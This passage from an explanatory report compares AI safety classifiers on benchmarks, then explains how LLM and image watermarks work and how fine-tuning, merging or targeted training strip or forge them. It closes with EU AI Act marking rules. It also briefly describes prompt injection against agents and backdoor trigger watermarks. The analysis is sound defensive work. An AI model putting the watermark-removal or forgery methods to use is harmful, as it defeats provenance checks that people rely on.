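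OpenAI also ran a harder internal test, giving the model several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy. The 120B version scored 46.3% and the 20B version 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model. OpenAI's internal safety classifier did best at 52.2%, but it was still wrong about at least one policy for nearly half of the texts.

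OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform it, especially on more complex risks. The model is also slow and expensive to run, so it is hard to use on every post on a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content that needs a closer look, and sometimes runs the slower check in the background while the user carries on.

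### Why rankings differ between tests

This table compares F1 scores for three classifiers on four tests. Where Qwen3Guard has two scores, the first is for the strict setting and the second for the loose one.

| Test | Qwen3Guard 4B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 68% or 81% | 83% | 74% |
| ToxicChat | 70% or 83% | 80% | 51% |
| 14-model benchmark | 76% | 38% | 47% |
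| BabelSafe, basic questions | 59% | 85% | 45% |

In the first two rows, the gpt-oss-safeguard scores come from OpenAI and the others from the Qwen team, so the testing conditions weren't identical. Gpt-oss-safeguard has the lowest score of the three in the 14-model benchmark and the highest in the last row. The last row comes from *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 17 regulatory documents to build a test in 13 language settings. On the test's basic questions, gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 94% and Qwen3Guard 4B had 40%.

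One reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the exact rule that each text might break, while Qwen3Guard had only its built-in list of harmful content. Such a list would hardly cover some of the rules, which concern how companies should develop and use AI. The result shows that a written policy helps when the rules are unusual, but it is weak evidence of which model better recognises ordinary abuse. Zhao and colleagues' own classifier, which was trained on other examples from the same benchmark, came first on the basic questions.

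Testers also write different policies for the same model. Harsh and colleagues wrote one for each category of harm. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the testers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the labelling rules they had developed for their own competing classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used one broad policy for three datasets, with exceptions for news, education and fiction. (Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, partnered on this comparison with NVIDIA, whose classifiers were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently.) A weak result for gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore be partly due to the policy it was given. This doesn't explain every defeat. *Exstill* gave gpt-oss-safeguard the same policy as its rivals, and Qwen3Guard 4B still came first.

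Labels are another source of disagreement. When Harsh and colleagues raised the Perspective score at which a text counts as unsafe from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of texts labeled unsafe in their benchmark fell from 55% to 24%. Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 69% to 34%, even though the texts and the model's answers had not changed. The top models kept their order. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a standard English benchmark labels too many harmless prompts as harmful, which makes classifiers appear to miss more than they do. Its developers have an interest in this conclusion because the corrected labels improve their classifier's score. But human judgments do vary. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to check a sample of their labels, the average agreement was 81.6%.

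The choice of threshold can also make a ranking misleading. In the Qwen team's tests on English prompts, whether Qwen3Guard scores higher with its strict or loose setting depends on the dataset. On Aegis, which defines harm broadly, the 4B version scores 91% with the strict setting and 76% with the loose one. On OpenAI's moderation set, the loose setting scores higher. For its headline average, the team picked the better setting for each dataset, which puts the 8B version first with 90.0%. With either setting used throughout, its average would be about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. A company can't switch settings to suit labels it hasn't seen, so the lower figure is a better guide to performance in practice.

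ShieldGemma's published F1 scores have a similar problem, because Google reports the score at the best threshold for each dataset. To avoid these problems, a company could label a few hundred of its own messages, then use half to choose a threshold and the other half to measure the errors.

### When harmful messages are rare

Benchmarks contain far more harmful text than most chatbots receive. In the 14-model benchmark, 55% of the texts are unsafe, compared with about 7% in ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts. The share is probably even lower for many services.

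Suppose again that a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. This time, its classifier has a recall of 84%, roughly the best in the benchmark, and a false positive rate of 5%, a figure invented for this example.

| | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 579 | 9,421 |

Only 84 of the 579 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If the company blocked every flagged message, it would block almost six harmless messages for each harmful one. With the 46% false positive rate that Qwen3Guard had in the benchmark, the classifier would flag 4,554 harmless messages, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the benchmark's safe texts come from a collection about toxicity and are harder to judge than everyday messages such as recipe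 requests.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the material. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of questions about images and documents, which the company assumed were all harmless. The model wrongly flagged 3% of one set, 6% of another and 0.1% of the third. In the example above, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alarms, and roughly 89% of the flags would be correct.

A second check can also help. Suppose the company passes the 579 flagged messages to a slower classifier that confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. About 76 harmful and 50 harmless messages would remain flagged, so 60% of the flags would now be correct, and the slower classifier would have run on less than 6% of the traffic. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's two-stage system. The gain would be smaller if the two classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and the second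 can't recover the 16 harmful messages that the first missed.

### Languages other than English

Some classifiers that work well in English work poorly in other languages. On the multilingual prompt set RTP-LX, the Qwen team measured an F1 score of 95% for NemoGuard in English, 35% in Indonesian and 21% in Arabic. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, scored 92% in English and 88% in Arabic, and averaged 84% across 30 less common languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, although Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 supports 12 languages, including Arabic, and NVIDIA reports an average of 89% on RTP-LX.

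African languages are a harder test for safety classifiers. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. For each question, they used language models to write a policy and conversations that followed or broke it. They then translated them into ten languages, among them Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. The table gives F1 scores.

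| Classifier | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 37% | 2% | 1% |

gpt-oss-safeguard performed better when the policy stayed in English, even if the conversation was in another language. The larger version scored almost 30 points lower when the policy was translated, and it did worse than the smaller version in all three conditions. Some of the decline may come from the translations, which were made with Google Translate. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to discard the worst ones, but native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages.

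OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard includes results in 14 languages, but they come from a general knowledge test in a chat setting. OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content in those languages.

### Long conversations and agents

Harm can build up over several messages that look innocent one by one, yet most tests use a single prompt. To train the first Llama Guard, Meta kept only the opening message of each conversation and added one reply. *UbuntuGuard* uses conversations of three to five turns, and the safety classifiers' English scores range from 37% for NemoGuard to 97% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Conversation length is probably not the main reason for this gap. The conversations break specific written policies, and the classifiers built to follow such policies did best. General-purpose models did just as well in English, with gpt-oss-20b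 scoring 98% without the extra safety training. Five turns is also short compared with the hours some people spend talking to a chatbot.

Length may matter more when a classifier checks a model's reasoning, the long and often disorganised text that some models write before they answer. The Qwen team collected reasoning and replies from several such models and labelled them by hand. On this set, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 59% and ShieldGemma 9B had 61%, compared with 84% for Qwen3Guard 4B, whose training data included text of this kind.

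Agents raise a different problem because they act as well as write. An agent that tidies someone's inbox might forward a confidential contract to a stranger with a polite covering note. A classifier that checks only for hateful, violent or sexual text would not flag the note. It would need information about the user's request and the recipient to catch the mistake.

Some developers have begun to address some of the risks from agents. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* says Meta optimised that version for conversations in which a model uses a search engine or runs code. IBM trained Granite Guardian 4.1 to flag risks from agents, and LLM Reference says the errors it detects include invented function calls, in which an agent makes up a command or its details. NVIDIA reports a score of 0.90 for Nemotron 3.5 on policies against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for an AI system in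 material such as a web page. This score measures whether the model recognises suspicious text, but an agent can also do damage without any such text. Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to include tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts. None of the benchmarks described here reports a recall or false positive rate for tool calls.

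## Watermarks and whether they survive changes to the model

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a program called a detector test whether a particular model produced a picture or text. It doesn't block anything. Most detectors need a key, a number that determines the signal's pattern and that the developer keeps secret. Developers can add the signal after generation, during generation or by changing the model itself, and this choice determines whether people who download the model also get the watermark.

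### When the signal goes in

A post-generation watermark is added to finished output in a separate step, like the one in the FLUX.2 code that changes a picture's pixels. Users can leave this step out. *RoboSignature* (Shaan, Banga and Mantri, 2024) says this can be as simple as removing one line of code.

A sampling watermark works while the model is generating. In a language model, separate code called the sampler picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the watermark is a rule that changes how it picks. In an image model that starts from random noise, a similar rule can govern the choice of noise. The signal is part of the output from the start, but the rule is still ordinary code outside the weights.

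To embed an in-weight watermark, the developer trains or edits the weights until the model's probabilities contain the signal, so an ordinary sampler produces marked output.

Only a watermark built into a model's weights stays with the model when people download it, because they choose the software that runs it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can sample directly from the model's probabilities and ignore the developer's sampling rules. A watermark in the weights works in any program, but users can still change the weights.

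### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known sampling rule for text in 2023. Before each new token, the sampler hashes the last few tokens together with the secret key to get a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number determines which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" at this step and which are "red". The developer chooses the share of green tokens, *p*, often a quarter or a half.

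The sampler then adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the score of every green token before converting the scores into probabilities. If *δ* is 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one, so green tokens that together had a probability of 50% now have 88%. The effect is much smaller where only one word fits. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 99% after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" happens to be red, its probability is still about 93% even if every other token is green. Sums, code and standard phrases therefore carry a weaker watermark than stories.

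To test a text, the detector uses the key to reconstruct the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the prompt or the model. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, describe the test as a comparison with chance: in unmarked text, the number of green tokens should follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For longer texts, a standard approximation is

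*z* = (*g* − *pT*) / √(*Tp*(1 − *p*))

where *T* is the number of tokens and *g* the number of green ones. The top is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. So *z* is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach. Suppose someone then fine-tunes the model, and a new text of the same length has 108 green tokens. The score falls to 8 / 7.07, or about 1.1, which roughly one in seven unmarked texts would reach. Some of the watermark remains, but it is too weak to identify this text.

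The developer chooses the minimum score that counts as a detection. A false positive rate of 1% corresponds to a *z* of about 2.33, or at least 117 green tokens out of 200. A stricter threshold of 4 requires 129. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A text of 100 tokens with 65% green tokens, the same share as in the first example, scores only 3.

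### What the release of SynthID Text provides

SynthID Text, Google's text watermark, also works at the sampling stage. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as "distortion-free", meaning that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The green-list rule lacks this property.

Google's open release of SynthID Text gives other developers a sampling rule for their own models. A company with a chatbot on its own servers can use it to mark every reply, and its customers can't switch the watermark off. But the release doesn't put a watermark into any model's weights, so someone who downloads a model can still run it with an ordinary sampler and get unmarked text. It also doesn't let outsiders check whether a text came from Google's own products, because that would require Google's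 private key.

### Teaching the rule to the model

A developer can move a watermark's sampling rule into a model's weights by distillation, which *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) introduced for this purpose. One copy of the model, the "teacher", generates text with the rule switched on, and a second copy, the "student", learns to imitate that text with the rule switched off.

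Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, use two versions of the method. In one, the teacher writes a large amount of marked text and the student trains on it. In the other, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token by minimising

loss = Σ KL(teacher's marked probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. After training, the student tends to choose green tokens without computing a hash or having the key, and the original detector works on its text.

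The student learns the watermarking rule imperfectly. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. For a weak green-list watermark, AUROC was 0.99 on the teacher's text and 0.84 on the student's. When the list depended on a longer stretch of preceding text, even a stronger watermark reached only 0.54 on the student's text. A developer could make the rule easier to learn by using the same green list at every step, but outsiders can work out a fixed list by studying the model's output.

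Distillation can also make the model slightly worse. When Xu and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into Llama 3 8B, the model's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 72.9% to 70.8%. Xue and colleagues used a different training set-up and found smaller losses, of less than one percentage point on each of four tests.

Some methods edit the weights directly. GaussMark adds a secret pattern of small random numbers to some of them, and its detector tests whether a text fits that pattern. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state *h* into a score for each token. The layer normally multiplies *h* by a matrix *U*. OpenStamp replaces *U* with *U* + Δ*W*, where

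Δ*W* = *GSP*

*P* places states with similar meanings close together, *S* selects from a stored set of green lists, and *G* raises the scores of the tokens on the selected list. Sentences with similar meanings therefore tend to get the same list, which helps the watermark survive rewording. After another model paraphrased text from Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 91% of samples at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 60% for a distilled green list.

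OpenStamp's detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original. Anyone with both sets of weights could subtract one from the other and recover Δ*W*, so the developer has to keep the original private and offer detection as an online service. The method is therefore no use for the many models whose unmarked weights are already public.

### Stable Signature for images

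Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an in-weight watermark for image models such as Stable Diffusion. These models first generate a compressed version of a picture, which a network called the decoder turns into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder.

As Shaan and colleagues explain, the developer starts by training a pair of networks. One hides a string of bits (zeros and ones) in pictures, and the other reads the bits back, even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. The developer keeps only the reader. The next step is to choose a message, here 48 bits long, and fine-tune the decoder until the reader finds that message in every picture it produces. The training minimises

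loss = message error + image difference

The first term penalizes bits that the reader gets wrong, and the second keeps the watermark invisible by penalizing visible differences from the original decoder's output. A developer could also give each customer a decoder that embeds a different message, and so trace a picture to one customer's copy.

The usual measure is bit accuracy, the share of the 48 bits that the reader recovers correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The formula for green tokens also applies here, with *T* = 48 and *p* = 0.5. A picture with 46 correct bits has a *z* of about 6.4, which is practically impossible to get by luck.

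Shaan and colleagues then trained a watermarked decoder further to scramble the message. Bit accuracy fell to between 50% and 56%, little better than guessing, while the pictures remained good. Fernandez and colleagues had already found that further training could weaken the watermark, but in their tests picture quality declined as well. The newer result is more worrying because it shows that someone can remove the watermark with little loss of picture quality.

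### Detection before and after changes

Most people who change a language model aren't trying to remove a watermark. They want it to run on a cheaper computer or do a particular job better. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether watermarks in Llama 2 7B survive four common changes:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory.
- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero.
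- Merging combines the weights of two related models.
- Fine-tuning can change all the weights or add a LoRA.

The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. Each text was about 200 tokens long. The fine-tuning figures are from the longer of two training runs.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
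| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on maths | 99% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning do little damage to the watermark because they are designed to keep the model's output as close as possible to the original. Fine-tuning on ordinary text reverses the effect of distillation, because the new examples contain green and red tokens in their normal proportions and the model relearns those proportions. Each test used only 100 texts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but a fall from 99% to 22% is far too large to be chance.

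The watermark may survive less well in use than the result for maths with a LoRA suggests, because these figures come from continuations of general web text. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a watermark fades faster on the subject of the fine-tuning, which is presumably what the new model's users will ask about. In an extreme case, Bakshi and colleagues trained models to follow instructions and could then detect a distilled green list in 95% of news-style texts but in only 9% of answers to instructions. OpenStamp did better, at 100% and 70%. The figures for answers matter more, since people mostly use such models to answer instructions.

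Detection falls similarly in newer models. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the training subject, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on maths, and detection of a distilled green list fell from 83% to 8%. Both teams used a false positive rate of 1%, so their percentages are lower than the table's would be for the same watermark.

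Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of further training and reported p-values, each the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. The next table converts their p-values for individual texts from Llama 2 7B, with a distilled green list, into approximate *z* scores.

| Further training | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Following instructions | 2.4 | 4.9 |
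| Instructions, then human preferences (DPO method) | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Instructions, then human preferences (RLHF method) | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| More general web text | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Training a small LoRA often leaves the watermark readable, but retraining all the weights on a large collection of text will probably erase it, even if the developer doesn't know the watermark is there.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could recognise a modified copy of its model by collecting many texts from it. This is easier because weak signals add up over many texts. Detection still worked after instruction training, but not after all the weights had been trained on more web text. Training in one language mostly removed the watermark in that language and left more of it in others.

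A backdoor watermark lasted much longer. The developer trains the model to give a particular response to a secret trigger phrase, and can later send the phrase to a service suspected of using the model. The trigger worked more than 80% of the time in Llama 3 8B, and the test remained conclusive after every kind of further training in the comparison. This method can help a company prove that a competitor copied its model, but it can't identify a fake news article because the model's ordinary output contains no signal.

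### Proposed repairs

The repair in *RoboSignature* adapts a method that other researchers developed to protect safeguards in language models. During training, the program repeatedly copies the image decoder, attacks the copy's watermark, and adjusts the original so that its message better survives such attacks. A second part of the training preserves picture quality. The repaired decoders had a bit accuracy of 96% to 99% before an attack and about 64% to 65% afterwards.

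An accuracy of 65% is better than the 50% to 56% without the repair, but it isn't enough to identify a picture. It means about 31 correct bits out of 48. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, about 3% of those pictures would match at least as well. A platform that checked a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 30,000. The decoder had also been trained against the kind of attack used in this test, so a different kind could do more damage. Shaan and colleagues call the improvement minor.

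Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, address a different problem, which is how to watermark a model that somebody has already fine-tuned. When they tried ordinary distillation on a maths model, its score on school maths problems fell almost to zero. WAPITI instead distils the watermark into the base model, the one from which the maths model was made, and records how much each weight changed. It then adds those changes to the fine-tuned model:

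marked fine-tuned weights = fine-tuned weights + *λ* × (marked base weights − base weights)

The number *λ* sets the strength of the watermark. The changes to the model that produce the watermark and the maths skill are nearly at right angles, so adding one hardly disturbs the other. One distillation can therefore work for every fine-tuned model from the same base. With a green-list watermark, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had a detection AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 and performed almost as well as before on maths and general knowledge. The chat version of Pythia, a smaller model, reached only 0.61, not far above chance.

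The added numbers must stay secret, because anyone who has them could subtract them. Many models can share the same numbers, so one leak could expose all of those models. Further fine-tuning still weakens the watermark. Chen and colleagues found that their models lost maths and question-answering skills at the same time, and they call this an effective defence because removing the watermark also damages the model. But a maths model without a watermark can also forget maths when it is trained on web text, and losing these skills would hardly deter someone who wants the model for writing propaganda.

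Other repairs have produced partial gains. Scharff and colleagues train a watermarked language model to prepare it for merging. During training, they blend it with its unmarked original and adjust it until the blend is also watermarked. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points and by as much as 51. Merging two fine-tuned expert models produced a stronger watermark than either had alone. They have not yet extended the method to SynthID.

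Xue and colleagues let the rule and the model adapt to each other during training, and train the model to resist the changes most likely to erase the signal. Their method, OpenMark, detected 92% of texts before fine-tuning on maths and 17% after the longest run. The latter is about twice the figure for a distilled green list, but still low. *MarkTune* (2025), which uses training to strengthen GaussMark's signal, reports that its watermark is very robust to attacks on the weights. The comparisons by Bakshi, Scharff and Xue and their colleagues don't include it, so it is unclear how it would do in them.

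Longer training on marked text also helps. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on about 9 billion tokens of it, over 200 times the usual amount. After fine-tuning on maths, the detection rate was 81% or 91%, depending on whether the model had first been trained on unmarked text. With the usual amount of marked text, it was 48%. After fine-tuning on web text, the longer-trained models reached only 57% to 63%. Training a large model this way would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the gain would be as big.

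### False accusations and forged marks

A detector can also flag text that the watermarked model didn't produce. Xue and colleagues set their threshold for a false positive rate of 1% and then checked it on new material. The detector wrongly flagged 1.06% of human texts, 1.28% of texts from the same model without a watermark, and 0.82% of texts from an unrelated model. These rates are close to the target, but 1% is high if being flagged leads to an accusation of cheating.

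Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 come from a model with this watermark. The detector catches 92% of those, or 460, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500, or 95, so about 83% of its flags are correct. If the students had used a version fine-tuned on maths, and detection had fallen to 17% as in the test, the detector would catch only 85 of the 500 but still wrongly flag 95 others, so 47% of its flags would be correct. The university could raise the threshold to accuse fewer honest students, but it would then catch even fewer cheats.

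With the green-list test, the developer can calculate the risk of a false positive because they know how many green tokens to expect in unmarked text from any source. OpenStamp's detector is more sensitive, but Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that its typical scores for unmarked text vary with the source, so no single threshold guarantees a particular false positive rate. A university would need to test the detector on essays like those of its own students, including people writing in a second language.

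*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that an attacker could also forge a company's watermark by teaching another model to imitate it, then publish offensive text that appears to come from the company. Gloaguen and colleagues consider this less serious for open-weight models, because anyone can already run such a model and get it to write offensive text with a genuine watermark. The watermark therefore doesn't show that the developer approved of the text.

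This argument covers the developer's reputation but not other people's. Müller and colleagues show that a forger can add some image watermarks to real photographs, so that a detector labels them as AI-generated. A politician could use this to dismiss a genuine but embarrassing picture. Even a clear detection therefore needs other evidence, such as the original file or a witness.

### When the detector finds nothing

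A watermark detector returns the same negative result for several kinds of text. A person may have written the text, or it may come from a model that never had a watermark or lost it through fine-tuning. The text may also be watermarked output that someone has reworded or that is too short to test.

In the university example with the fine-tuned model, the detector misses 415 of the 500 machine-written essays. An unflagged essay therefore has about a 4.2% chance of coming from that model, compared with 5% for an essay picked at random, so a negative result gives the university almost no information. The detector also covers only one model, so a student who used a different one would pass as easily as a student who used none.

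Other ways of labelling content have the same gap. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission about the marking duties in the EU's AI Act, finds that no technique is a complete solution in every context. Fritz gives the example of a picture that loses its signed record of origin when someone crops and resaves it. A platform could label that picture "source unverifiable", and the same label would suit any picture or text in which a detector finds no watermark.

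## What laws and licences require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer text, image, audio or video generators to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must also be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (readable by other people's software), as far as this is technically feasible.

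The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the law, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute about what Article 50 means.

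### Systems, models and open licences

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Article 50(2), which requires AI output to be marked, applies only to systems. A developer who publishes only the weights therefore doesn't have to mark the pictures other people make with them, but does have to mark the output of its own website. The Commission only encourages model developers to build marking into their models.

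Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the EU AI Act but not from Article 50, so anyone who publishes a finished image app under an open licence must ensure that its output is marked. The marking duty doesn't cover free and open-source components, such as models, adapters, data and software tools, unless they amount to a system themselves. It is less clear whether the duty covers a release that bundles weights with a ready-to-run program.

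Some output needs no mark, including source code, single words, translations, and photographs that a system has only sharpened or brightened. The rules cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, although the European Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use there should not be enough on its own.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, under an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized companies). The transition period ended only days ago, so regulators have had little time to enforce the rule against older systems.

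### What the Code of Practice asks

The terms "effective" and "robust" are too vague to build software from, so the Commission had six independent experts write a more detailed guide. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June, sets out what companies that sign it will do. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the Code adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its marking is good enough.

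For pictures, audio and video, signatories use at least two layers of marking:

- Metadata in the file records that the content is AI-generated, with a digital signature that reveals tampering.
- An imperceptible watermark sits in the content itself, where it is harder to remove than metadata.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and very short text doesn't need one. Text longer than 200 tokens must have a watermark, but the Code allows it to be less reliable than in very long text. Signatories must also offer a free detector, though they may limit access to the text detector to experts such as journalists and researchers. By 2 February 2027, different companies' watermark detectors must work together so that people don't have to try each one in turn (Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026)).

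Signed metadata is hard to secure in downloadable software because the program needs a secret key to sign files, and anyone who downloads the program could extract the key and sign whatever they like. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys for systems that run on the user's own machine. A signature made on such a system is weaker evidence of where a picture came from.

### The dropped requirement for marks in the weights

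The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), from December 2025, would have required much more of open-weight developers who signed it. Under the draft, signatories who supply models to other companies "will implement relevant marking techniques at the model level". For open-weight models, this meant encoding marks in the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).

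The second draft, in March 2026, eased the duties on model developers, and the final Code does not include that requirement. Developers are only "encouraged to implement watermarking at the model level", and the Code defines "encouraged" as optional and not legally required.

The Code's final wording is also looser about what counts as a model-level watermark. Its example of "model watermarking" is a mark that the system adds while generating, which would include a sampling watermark. A developer could therefore follow the Code's advice and still publish weights that produce unmarked output.

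The case for softening the rule was reasonable, because text watermarks built into a model's weights often fade when someone fine-tunes the model. A strict rule would have required something developers can't yet do reliably. But the softer rule shifts the work to those who build websites and apps on open models, and many of them are much smaller operations than the companies that trained the models.

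### An audit of 50 image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how common marking was before the law required it. They chose 50 widely used image generators in four categories:

- Ten were end-to-end systems, in which a company runs its own model. The researchers found them through a Google search and kept those that people in Europe could use for free.
- Thirty came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, 15 from each. Half of these openly used another company's model, usually through an API. The other half used a model under their own brand without naming its source.
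- Ten ran on Hugging Face. Five were the most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the model's page, and five were popular small apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces.

The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, one of a PhD student and another realistically faking Donald Trump at McDonald's. If a system refused the second, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then read each system's documentation and any public code, inspected the pictures' metadata, and ran the available detectors for Google's watermark, an open-source watermark used by Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, and C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of origin.

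The table gives the number of systems in each category, counted from the paper's list of results.

| Category | Systems | Hidden mark | Hidden mark on some images only | Visible label on every image | Visible label that users can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, own service | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another company's model, named | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
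| Another company's model, own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 38% of the systems had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate deepfake labelling. The 38% is a generous count because it includes five systems that marked only some of their pictures, without which it would be 28%. It also includes six that used only ordinary metadata, which anyone can strip and which social media sites often remove automatically. Google's Gemini was the only one of the 50 systems in which the researchers found both metadata and an invisible watermark, the combination the Code now calls for.

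Article 50(4) requires a visible label on deepfakes, but it places that duty on deployers, the people and organisations that use a system for more than private purposes. For example, an advertising agency that publishes a fake picture of a celebrity has to label it. The company whose tool made the picture has to add the hidden mark, but the Code only encourages it to offer a labelling button. The 8% figure for visible labels therefore doesn't mean that the other 92% of these companies would be breaking the law today.

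The results for Hugging Face matter most for open models. Stability AI's instructions for Stable Diffusion XL include an invisible watermark, but the researchers found none when they ran the model from its Hugging Face page. They also found none in FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier model from Black Forest Labs. Watermarking was a separate step for both models, and whoever set up each page had evidently left it out. Six apps and websites had the open-source watermark but didn't mention it in their documentation, and some of their developers may not have known it was there.

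The audit could have missed marks that companies kept secret, and saving a picture without a download button may have removed its metadata. It also dates from 2025, when marking was voluntary, so it can't show how many companies comply now. Only a handful of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from companies based in the EU, which will make enforcement harder.

### A ban that works as a duty to filter

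Since 2 December 2026, another part of the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, such as "nudifier" apps. It also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

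The second part effectively requires filtering in general-purpose image generators. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises companies to filter their training data and use classifiers on input and output. An open licence gives no exemption here either. A website that relied on Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker would probably struggle to argue that it was an effective safeguard, since the checker can't tell whether the person in a picture is real or has consented.

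The ban is less clear for a developer who releases an image program with a good filter that users can then delete. Courts will have to decide whether a safeguard must withstand deliberate removal to count as effective.

### California and China

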